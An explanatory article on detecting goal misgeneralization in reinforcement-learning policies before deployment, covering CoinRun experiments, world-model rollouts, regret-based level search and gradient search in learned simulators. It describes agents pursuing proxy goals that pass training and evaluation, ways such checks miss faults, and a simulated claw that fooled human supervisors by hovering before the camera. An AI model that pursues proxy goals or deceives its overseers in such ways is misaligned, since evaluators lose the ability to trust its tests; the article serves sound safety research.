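# Searching imagined rollouts for goal misgeneralization before deploying a policy

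## Goal misgeneralization, world models and the proposed check

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and still ran quite skilfully to the right-hand end.

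Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. A robot or software agent could have the same sort of fault, pass every test its developers ran, and show the fault only after release. One proposal for catching it earlier is to run the agent inside a learned model of its environment, change the conditions there, and watch what it does.

### Intended goals and proxy goals

A policy is the trained function that picks an agent's next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, designers train the policy by trial and error. Each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In CoinRun, collecting the coin earns a reward of 10 and nothing else earns any, so the intended goal, the one the designers wanted and rewarded, is to collect the coin. "Move right" is a proxy goal, a different goal that earned the same reward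 in training because moving right always led to the coin.

The CoinRun agent received correct feedback throughout training, but that feedback happened to be the same for both goals. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the feedback was correct, because this separates goal misgeneralization from the better-known failure in which designers write a flawed reward and the agent exploits the flaw.

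Goal misgeneralization appears only under a shift, a difference between training conditions and testing or deployment conditions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies shifts by which part of the setup changes. The agent may start from a different place, stationary obstacles may start to move, the same events may earn rewards and penalties of a different size, or the agent's view may be offset by one grid cell both horizontally and vertically. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only the starting layout.

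A distribution shift can also cause a capability failure, in which the policy stops acting competently at all. This is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues illustrate both with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected penalty after penalty. Its competence made the result worse, since an agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

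Langosco and colleagues turn the distinction into a definition with two requirements. The policy must earn low reward under the changed conditions, and its behaviour must still look goal-directed. They count behaviour as goal-directed if the agent's observed paths are more probable, on average, under the assumption that something pursuing a reward function produced them than under the assumption that a mechanical policy with no goal did. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define low reward. This hardly matters in CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, but if a robot does half of a household task, somebody has to choose a threshold for low reward.

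Shah and colleagues also require that the policy be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do so. Otherwise, they call it a capability failure. They say a policy has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, which does not imply that the policy represents the goal internally or desires it.

Agents' behaviour outside training may be consistent enough to describe in terms of goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested 108 agents that had learned to reach one particular object, or two in succession, in small mazes. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first across 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted on some of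 the pairs. These scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of the held-out pairs, although training had not required such consistency. The result comes from toy mazes, but it makes it reasonable to ask which goal an agent's choices serve in a new situation.

### Why training scores can hide the fault

Unlike mazes with two objects, most training situations don't force an agent to choose between the intended goal and a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this distinction. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does worse on the intended goal by more than some amount C. For example, a CoinRun level is non-distinguishing if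 the coin is at the right-hand end, and distinguishing if the coin is on a side ledge halfway along.

They then ask how rare distinguishing levels must be for a policy with the wrong goal to pass training. Suppose total reward on a level runs from 0 to 1, and training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, and it passes if α ≤ ε. If one training level in a thousand is distinguishing and ε is 0.01, the average loss is at most a tenth of the tolerance.

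After deployment, distinguishing levels may make up a much larger share, β, and the same policy can then fall short of the best average by more than β times C. The theorem shows only that such a policy can pass training. Whether training produces it depends on what the algorithm learns most easily. Still, the theorem explains why a good training score is weak evidence about a policy's goals, and why anyone looking for the fault has to search deliberately for distinguishing levels.

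### World models and imagined rollouts

A world model is a learned network that predicts what follows from a situation and an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes one common form as p(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t), the probability of the next observation o_{t+1} given the history h_t of everything the agent has seen and done so far and its current action a_t. Developers train the network on recordings of an environment to give high probability to what actually came next.

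A tester can run a policy in a world model instead of the real environment. In CoinRun, for example, the tester would supply an opening picture of a level. The policy picks an action based on the picture, such as jumping to the right. The world model uses the picture and the action to generate the next picture, with the character in mid-air. The policy then picks its next action from that generated picture, and the two continue this way for as long as the tester likes. The resulting sequence is an imagined rollout.

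The policy reacts to the model's images at every step, which Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) call closed-loop evaluation in *WorldFailBench*. This is a stricter test than replaying recorded actions and checking the video, because a wrong image changes what the policy does next. As a result, the same policy may take different actions in different world models (*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, 2026). Small errors also compound, because each prediction becomes the input to the next (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

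Some world models predict images or video, so a person can watch the rollout and see whether the character went for the coin. Others predict only what the agent needs to choose well, mainly reward and value (the total reward expected from that point on). Wang and colleagues give MuZero, a game-playing system that searches ahead with a learned model, as the standard example. Rollouts in such models are strings of numbers, which are much harder to inspect for a misplaced goal.

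It also matters whether the check uses the agent's own world model or a separate one. The agent's own model is the one it plans with or was trained inside. A separate model is trained apart from the policy, which never uses it to choose actions. Testing in the agent's own model takes little extra work because the model already exists, and *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that one learned model can now host both the training of a policy and the audit of the result. Such an audit is less independent, however. Wang and colleagues hold that the value of such evidence depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system it evaluates, and on whether the simulated conditions cover the ones that matter. If the policy and the model share data or internal representations, both can fail in the same situations.

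A separate model is better suited to the check, but its builders may have trained it on the same recordings as the policy, so separateness alone doesn't guarantee much. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for a policy that visits new states.

A more accurate world model does not make the agent less prone to goal misgeneralization either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned world model and scores its plans with a learned reward predictor. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures. But if the reward predictor is systematically biased, the same improvement can increase goal misgeneralization, because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently.

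### The check

The proposed check has four steps:

1. Bring about a shift that separates the intended goal from a proxy goal, for instance by starting from a picture of a level with the coin in an unusual place.
2. Roll the policy out in the world model from there.
3. Judge whose goal the behaviour served. The judge may be a person, a program or a learned reward predictor.
4. Confirm anything suspicious in the real environment.

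A low score alone doesn't show goal misgeneralization, because a capability failure also gives a low score. The judge also needs to determine whether the agent competently pursued a different goal.

CoinRun doesn't require a learned model for this, since Langosco and colleagues could move the coin in the game itself and watch what happened. That makes it a good place to try the check, because its results can easily be compared with what happens in the actual game. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team went through all four steps with a two-armed robot. The first reason they give for using a video model is safety. To test on hardware whether a robot will close a laptop on a pair of scissors, or grab for a block next to someone's hand, a tester has to use real scissors and a real hand.

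Ordinary physical tests are also slow. Zhang and colleagues note that they take up robot time, need people to supervise, and require resetting the scene after every attempt. Zhu adds that many real situations can't be returned to the same starting point. A hand-built simulator avoids some of these problems, but someone has to model every object in it, and soft objects and people are especially hard to model. The Gemini Robotics Team say that making a simulator look like the real scene can take months.

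Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) argue in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that a single world model could in principle evaluate any policy on any task, because there is only one physical world with one set of laws. The premise is true, but a trained model has seen only part of the world, and a distribution shift is by definition a move away from the part it has seen.

A faulty policy can pass the check in three ways. The simplest is that the tester never tries the shift that would reveal the fault. Someone who repaints the walls of every CoinRun level but leaves the coin at the end won't learn whether the policy is pursuing the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list world models as one place to train an agent on distinguishing levels, but they assume that such levels are available. They concede that one may need a different approach if every level available before deployment is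 non-distinguishing.

The tester may also try the right shift but get a wrong prediction from the world model. For example, a model trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end might be given a picture with the coin halfway along. It might let the coin fade out after a few frames and draw a new one by the far wall, where the agent picks it up. A plausible-looking prediction that departs from what the real environment would do is called a hallucination. Hallucinations are more likely where coverage is thin, meaning that the training data barely represent the situation and action in question. The policy and the model have a shared blind spot when the policy handles a situation wrongly and the model also predicts it wrongly, so that the check misses the failure.

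Finally, the judge may miss a fault that the rollout shows. A program that counts "reached the end of the level" as success would pass the CoinRun agent every time. People miss faults too. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that human supervisors were training to grasp a ball, and that learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it looked like a grasp. Automated judges often get very little information. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, the judge is Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic, and it receives only the first, middle and last frames of each rollout. If a robot picked up the wrong object and put it back between two of those frames, the judge would not see it.

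The experiments with CoinRun, agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and robots each bear on one or more of these three weaknesses. Any one of them can hide a fault, so the check works only if all three steps succeed, and their success rates multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers find a revealing shift half the time, the model then predicts its consequences correctly in 80% of cases, and the judge notices what happened in 90% of those. The check would catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, of faulty policies and pass the rest.

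Confirming finds in the real environment removes false alarms but doesn't catch missed failures, because testers check only behavior that looked wrong in the model. A confirmed find is therefore good evidence of a fault, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that there is none. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model that misrepresents failures can make a policy look ready for deployment when a small change to the scene would make it fail.

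## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

Three research groups have trained a CoinRun agent, moved the coin in the real game and counted the outcomes. Any check run inside a learned model should at least be able to reproduce their results.

### Training and testing the agent

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took roughly 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agent saw only the screen image. Platforms, enemies and obstacles changed from level to level, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin ended the episode.

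The agent ran past the coin in a test on new levels, where each coin was in a random spot that the character could reach. The 100,000 training levels had varied enough to teach the agent to handle unfamiliar terrain, but the coin had always been at the right-hand end.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in a share of the training levels. They counted capability failures, where the character died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, where it missed the coin and reached the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000) made goal misgeneralization far less common, and larger shares reduced it further.

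Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. That was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level at test time, including far to the left of any it had seen.

A little variety does not always cure the fault, as a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows. They trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear in a region around the corner, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A developer who has varied the position of the coin or the cheese somewhat therefore still has to test whether the variation was enough.

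### Why the score needs a baseline

A character running to the right will touch some coins by accident, so the share of coins collected can make a faulty agent look half-competent. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a baseline policy that never looks at the screen. The baseline switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, and it collected the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which Armstrong and colleagues think could come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent's behavior supported this explanation. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand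 wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

A second kind of baseline makes the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues ran their original agent for 1,000 episodes in levels with invisible coins, and it earned nearly the same reward as with visible ones. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often a policy that ignored coins would miss them. Their agent's rate of goal misgeneralization was somewhat lower than this baseline, even when its training levels had no randomly placed coins. The groups used different baselines, so the figures are not directly comparable. It is unclear from these figures whether the coin slightly influences the agent, but most of the coins it collects are clearly accidents.

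The baselines also help with a gap in the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires low reward but doesn't specify what counts as low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* finds that Shah and colleagues did not set a formal reference value either, except in a couple of examples. For CoinRun, the score of a policy that ignores the coin is a natural reference. An agent that scores about the same as that policy has shown no sign of pursuing the coin, whether that score is 20% or 59%.

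The other half of the definition, that behaviour must still look goal-directed, is harder to compute. Langosco and colleagues tried it on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they had constructed to represent different kinds of policy. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random after a change of starting point. However, the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. In CoinRun, a program can more simply record whether the character got the coin, reached the end without it, or did neither.

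### Colour against shape

The proxy goal in CoinRun is a direction, but Langosco and colleagues also built a maze in which the proxy is a visual feature. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, so it could not rely on position. At test time they replaced the yellow line with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to get there), so if the designers wanted it to seek lines, it had learned the wrong goal.

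In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested whether such agents prefer colour to shape by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and running them for more than 10 million episodes. They first found that shrinking the picture given to the agent in the original setup made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent may therefore have sometimes chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

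Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both were always visible, and most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. They attribute most of the apparent preference for colour to this arbitrary choice. Their measure of channel preference explained about half of the variation between agents on black backgrounds (R² = 0.56), so other factors must also have contributed.

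The agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the selection of training levels. Some seeds gave very unusual results. Of 512 agents that had learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

A tester who tries only the red line will describe the fault wrongly and may predict the wrong behaviour in the next situation. A result for one trained policy also doesn't carry over to another, even one trained the same way with a new seed, so developers have to run the check again on the policy they intend to release.

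### The value estimate disagrees with the behaviour

The CoinRun agent's network outputs a policy, which picks the next action, and a value estimate, which predicts the total reward still to come from the current situation. During training, the algorithm uses the value estimate to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected, but the agent does not use it to choose actions.

The agent's value estimate is available for every image, but it seems unsuitable as the judge because it doesn't appear to respond to the coin. Langosco and colleagues collected 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the value estimates. The average was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

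The value estimate therefore favours the end wall. That suggests two possible proxy goals, "move right" and "go to the wall", which lead to the same behaviour on ordinary levels because the wall stops the character. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An agent whose behaviour matched its value estimate would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall and was lower after it had passed through.

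The agent had thus learned two different proxies for the coin. Its value estimate tracked the wall, while its behaviour was to move right. Training could not correct the difference because touching the coin ended the episode before the character could go any further.

The agent's own value estimate therefore cannot serve as the judge. Suppose the tester compares two rollouts. In one, the character climbs to a side ledge and takes the coin halfway through the level. In the other, it runs past the ledge to the end wall. The value estimate would be higher for the final images of the second rollout, so a judge that relied on it would give the better score to the rollout that misses the coin. The estimate would also be a poor guide to the agent's next actions, because it would lead the tester to expect the character to stay at the wall.

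The same worry applies to any reward predictor trained only on levels with the coin at the end, because every reward in its training data came beside the wall. The predictor might still learn to detect coins, but it could fit that data without doing so. This matters most for agents whose own models predict reward and value but not images, since the tester then has little else to examine.

The value estimate is modestly useful as a probe. If it barely changes when a tester removes the coin from a scene, that is a reason for suspicion. But a large change would not rule out goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue a proxy even if its value estimate were correct in every situation.

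### Searching for distinguishing levels in the game itself

All the tests so far depended on someone thinking of the right change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that automatically searches for levels that reveal the fault, using the ordinary game rather than a learned model of it. They used it to train agents without the fault, but the level search could also look for failures in a finished policy.

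They use the term "proxy-distinguishing shift" for a shift that makes distinguishing levels more common. Moving the CoinRun coin from the end of every level to random places is an extreme example, because none of the training levels were distinguishing.

The search looks for levels with high regret. Regret is the gap between what the best possible policy would earn on a level and what the current policy earns:

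regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the current policy, and V is the expected total reward for the intended goal. If the coin is at the right-hand end, a policy that always runs right has about zero regret. If the coin is on a side ledge and the policy misses it, regret is close to the full value of the coin. High regret thus picks out levels where the proxy fails, even if the searcher does not know what the proxy is.

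Searching for low scores would work less well than searching for high regret. If the coin is sealed behind a wall, every policy scores zero, so a search for low scores would choose that level even though it reveals nothing about the policy's goal. A search for high regret would ignore it because its regret is zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried searching for low scores in a maze with cheese. In most of their runs, around 80% of the levels collected were impossible to solve. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

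During training, the search picks levels with high regret, the agent trains on them until its regret falls, and the search looks for new ones. The aim is to find a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy is safe from goal misgeneralization under any mix of the available levels. If the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every available level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one it meets after deployment. The guarantee weakens if the policy sees only part of the level, and it doesn't cover levels outside the available set.

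### How the search performed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. Keys and Chests rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is a good strategy. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that still collects every key wastes time.

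They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training drew levels at random from this mixture. The simpler search method kept a store of 4,096 high-regret levels, replayed them, and regularly drew new candidates from the mixture. The more advanced method also edited stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and kept the edited versions if their regret was high.

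Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralization in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The agents that misgeneralized still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, which shows that they had kept their skills but were pursuing the wrong goal.

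The search did better in most cases. In Cheese in the Corner, every search method produced agents that followed the cheese when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some methods succeeded with smaller shares. The strongest combination edited levels and calculated the exact reward the best policy could earn. It succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

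Longer ordinary training was not a good substitute for the search methods. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, agents under ordinary training gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not achieve what most of the search methods achieved in 200 million.

The percentages don't transfer to other environments, because the share a designer needs depends on details as small as how the input encodes an object. In Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately represented the dish six times in the agent's input and the cheese only once, to make the dish easier to learn. When they represented the dish only once, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small shares.

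### Where the search fails

The best possible score can be calculated exactly only because the mazes are simple enough to solve with a graph algorithm. In a more realistic environment, the search has to estimate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on a level, which made the more advanced method worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests.

The agent's own experience limits the regret estimate. If its best past score on a level is low, the estimated regret is also low, and the search discards the level. This is most likely on hard levels, where the agent rarely gets a good score by luck. A maze agent that always goes to the corner may never touch the cheese, and then the estimated regret is zero on the levels that would reveal the fault.

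Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found that existing regret estimates miss the hardest levels more generally. They used mazes in which a locked door only occasionally blocks the way to the goal, so few random levels require the key. Methods that draw random levels and replay the best ones worked in small mazes but failed in larger ones. Mead and colleagues proposed a new estimate, based on how far the agent falls short of the best value it predicted along the way, and built levels piece by piece as the agent explored them. Both changes improved results, especially in larger mazes.

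They did not test goal misgeneralization, and their method may not suit it. To keep out impossible levels, the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. A level that the agent could solve but never does, because it always pursues the proxy, would also get zero. The estimate also relies on the agent's learned value function, which in CoinRun had learned the wrong goal too. A separate solver, or a second agent that had learned the intended goal, would avoid both problems, but someone would have to supply it.

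Even where the search generally succeeds, it also leaves gaps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested trained agents on 122 levels each, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in a different position every time. Some agents that did well overall still failed when the cheese was in particular positions, so a good average on distinguishing levels can hide a few places where the agent fails.

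If no training level is distinguishing, a method that only replays or copies levels cannot find one. When 0% of training levels were distinguishing, the editing method succeeded only if Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits to move the cheese to a random place, so someone still had to decide that the cheese's position could change. Shah and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty with adding variety to training, because designers have to anticipate every relevant kind of change before deployment. Designers often fail to do this even in image classification, a much simpler setting.

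The search also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels it finds. This is easy in CoinRun because the game records when the character touches the coin. Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without a reward on the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, and a proprietary algorithm compared images from them with images from training. It produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to the right-hand end and one to the coin, and a person could choose between them by looking at one image for each. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The method still needed levels in which the coin had moved.

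### How many random levels a tester needs

A tester without a search method can simply draw levels at random and watch the agent. If a share s of the levels is distinguishing, the chance that n random levels include none is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − s)

| Share of distinguishing levels | Random levels needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
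|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

A tester can meet a distinguishing level without catching the fault, because the agent may touch the coin by accident. If distinguishing levels make up 2% of all levels and the agent visibly misses the coin in 40% of them, only 0.8% of all levels would reveal the problem, and the tester would need about 373 levels instead of 149. In practice the number would be higher still, because the tester has to notice the miss and a single miss could be bad luck.

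Running a few thousand CoinRun levels takes little time. With a physical robot, 2,995 attempts at two minutes each would take about 100 hours, not counting scene resets. A directed search or a faster test environment would help most in cases like the robot's.

The last row of the table describes the levels on which the original CoinRun agent trained. The coin was always at the end of the level, so a tester could have run the agent on all 100,000 levels, or a million more from the same generator, without seeing it run past a coin. A learned simulator of CoinRun has the same limit if the coin is at the end in all of its training recordings.

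## A learned simulator of CoinRun with the agent inside it

A learned simulator that is a neural network has gradients, so a program can calculate how much any output would rise or fall after a small change to each input. Developers use gradients to train networks, and a tester could use them to search for bad rollouts. The real game is ordinary program code, so a tester can change a level and run it again but cannot calculate which change would make the agent behave worse.

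*Saliency as causality* is a web article about an attempt to do this with CoinRun. It is an unfinished draft with no list of authors, and it has notes such as "TODO: Statistics" in place of some results. It mostly describes what the team saw, without counts. *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, by Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, is a set of slides for a talk by Lee Sharkey that appears to cover the same work. The slides also credit Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco, who had worked on the original CoinRun study.

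### How the simulator works

The team trained a CoinRun agent and then froze its network. They built the simulator as a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, here a sequence of play, into a short list of numbers called the latent vector and learns to rebuild the input from that list. To rebuild the sequence, the simulator produces a picture, the frozen agent picks an action from that picture, and a small recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) predicts what comes next. Because the agent supplies the actions, training only has to teach the simulator how the game responds.

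A simulator trained this way might learn to reproduce the agent's usual play instead of learning the rules of the game. To check for this, the team replaced the agent with an untrained one, and then with a fixed program that always jumped right. They report that the game still behaved roughly realistically both times.

It is worth testing a world model with a controller other than its own agent. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports on the world models of five agents that played Pong well. Each model produced consistent pictures when its own agent was playing, but an outside controller, trained in the real game, exposed errors in how the models handled the ball and paddles. The CoinRun simulator passed a similar test, but the results were judged only by eye.

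### Searching with gradients

Suppose a tester wants rollouts in which the agent's value estimate falls sharply, which may mean that something went unexpectedly wrong. Let D(z) be the agent's value estimate in the first half of a rollout minus its estimate in the second half, where z is the latent vector that the rollout grew from. The tester starts with a random z, generates the rollout, and calculates the gradient of D back through every picture and action to z. Then comes a small step in the direction that increases D:

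z ← z + η · ∂D/∂z

Here η is the step size. After many repetitions, the rollout shows a level in which the agent's chances of success drop sharply, without anyone having to devise it beforehand.

Chiswick and colleagues searched for rollouts with high or low value throughout, rising or falling value, chosen sequences of actions, or strong activity in a particular neuron of the agent's memory.

The method extends an earlier one that worked on single images. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an image generator on 10,000 frames of a game and searched its latent space in the same way. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they searched for images in which the agent strongly favoured each possible action. Whichever action they searched for, many of the images showed almost no oxygen left, a situation in which surfacing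 was the only sensible choice. When they ran the agent in the real game, it died mostly from suffocation rather than collisions.

Rupprecht and colleagues' driving experiment comes closer to goal misgeneralization. They trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe, then searched for images in which the agent expected a low future reward. The images showed traffic lights and other cars, but never a car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learned that pedestrians matter. When they moved it to a version with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

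The clue in the driving case was something missing from the search results. A CoinRun tester could look for a similar gap by searching for high-value pictures and checking whether they have a coin in common or only an end wall. But the absence of something, such as a coin away from the wall, is evidence about the agent only if the simulator can draw it.

### What the search would overlook

Searching for falling value would probably not expose the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin. The agent's value estimate barely responds to the coin, so it does not drop when the agent leaves one behind. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. A search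 guided by the agent's own value estimates is more likely to find buzzsaws and chasms, which helps identify capability failures.

A reward predictor outside the agent might do better. Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, trained a world model of CoinRun together with a separate network that predicts rewards and the end of an episode. They then trained agents entirely inside the model, returning most often to starting pictures where the agent had done better than its value estimate predicted. At each step this surprise is

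δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

where r is the predicted reward and V is the agent's value estimate, and only positive surprises count towards the score. Suppose the agent expects 4 and blunders into a coin worth 10, which ends the episode. The surprise is 10 + 0 − 4 = 6, and the search marks that start as interesting. If the agent runs past the coin, it gets no reward and had expected none there, so the surprise is about zero. The search would find the lucky accidents and skip the misses.

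Güzel and colleagues used the score to train better agents, and it worked. On unseen levels of the real game, their agents averaged 6.20 out of 10, against 5.31 for the best of six methods that learned from the same recordings without a simulator. A search for goal misgeneralization would need a different target, such as a large gap between the agent's value estimate and an independent prediction of the reward.

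An unconstrained search tends to find meaningless patterns that happen to strongly activate the agent's network. Rupprecht and colleagues prevent this by penalizing latent vectors that are unlikely under the distribution the generator was trained with. In a CoinRun simulator, the same penalty would work against even a good search target, because it would pull the search back towards levels like the recorded ones, where the coin is at the end.

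### Swapping a buzzsaw for a box

The CoinRun draft also uses the simulator to test what the agent's internal activity does. Single neurons in the agent's memory were mostly hard to interpret, so the draft analyzes directions, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that tend to occur together. One direction seemed to correspond to buzzsaws, which kill the character, and another to boxes, which it can land on safely.

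Whenever the agent's internal state moved in the buzzsaw direction, the team moved it in the box direction instead. In the resulting rollouts, the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. Another swap, between a chasm and a chasm with an island in it, led to many more fatal jumps. The draft has only a placeholder for the percentages and includes no test in the real game, so the size of the effect is unknown.

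The swap produces a failure without anyone designing a level to cause it. It could show how a policy would act if it mistook one thing for another, but it needs a direction to swap. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the agent has no internal representation of the coin, a tester can't use the swap to find out what the agent would do if it noticed a coin.

### Admitted flaws and a plan for retraining

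The team turned off CoinRun's background images to make the game easier to simulate, but the rollouts still had flaws. For example, play sometimes resumed after the character reached the coin, which ends the episode in the real game. CaveFlyer has richer dynamics and seemed out of reach for a network of that size, although the team never finished training a simulator for it.

The simulator also follows only the agent's most probable action at each step, so an agent that usually jumps a chasm but walks into it one time in fifty would appear to jump it every time. Finally, the gradients have to pass through the agent, so the method does not suit agents with non-differentiable parts, such as hand-written rules.

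The draft ends by proposing a way to remove faults as well as find them. The team would search for situations that the agent values highly and people consider bad, freeze the simulator, unfreeze the agent, and penalize the behaviour in simulation. This search suits the CoinRun fault better than a search for falling value, because the agent places a high value on reaching the wall without the coin. But the agent might learn to avoid the fault only as it appears in the simulator, so finding no fault there after this training would be weak evidence that it is gone.

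They also suggest that future agents may have their own world models, in which case an outside simulator might need to learn only where the agent's model is wrong.

### Random play and competent play

Later simulators of CoinRun are much larger, and many of them follow Genie, a Google DeepMind system that learns a playable environment from video. Genie's original CoinRun experiment used recordings of an agent pressing buttons at random. In *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration*, Kazemi, Savov and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Genie as GenieRedux and asked whether recordings of a competent agent would work better. A random player rarely gets far from the start of a level, so its recordings show little of the rest, and a simulator trained on them overfits to the opening scenes.

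They collected 88,000 episodes of random play and trained a model on them. Then they trained a CoinRun agent by reinforcement learning, recorded 10,000 episodes of its play, and trained the model further on those. In each test, the model received one real picture and the actions that followed, and predicted the next ten pictures. The table gives results for the version that receives the agent's actual actions.

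| Test recordings | Model's training data | Image distance (FID, lower is better) | Pixel accuracy (PSNR in decibels, higher is better) | Controllability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent play | Random play only | 19.51 | 31.66 | 0.70 |
| Competent play | Random, then competent play | 12.40 | 34.44 | 1.89 |
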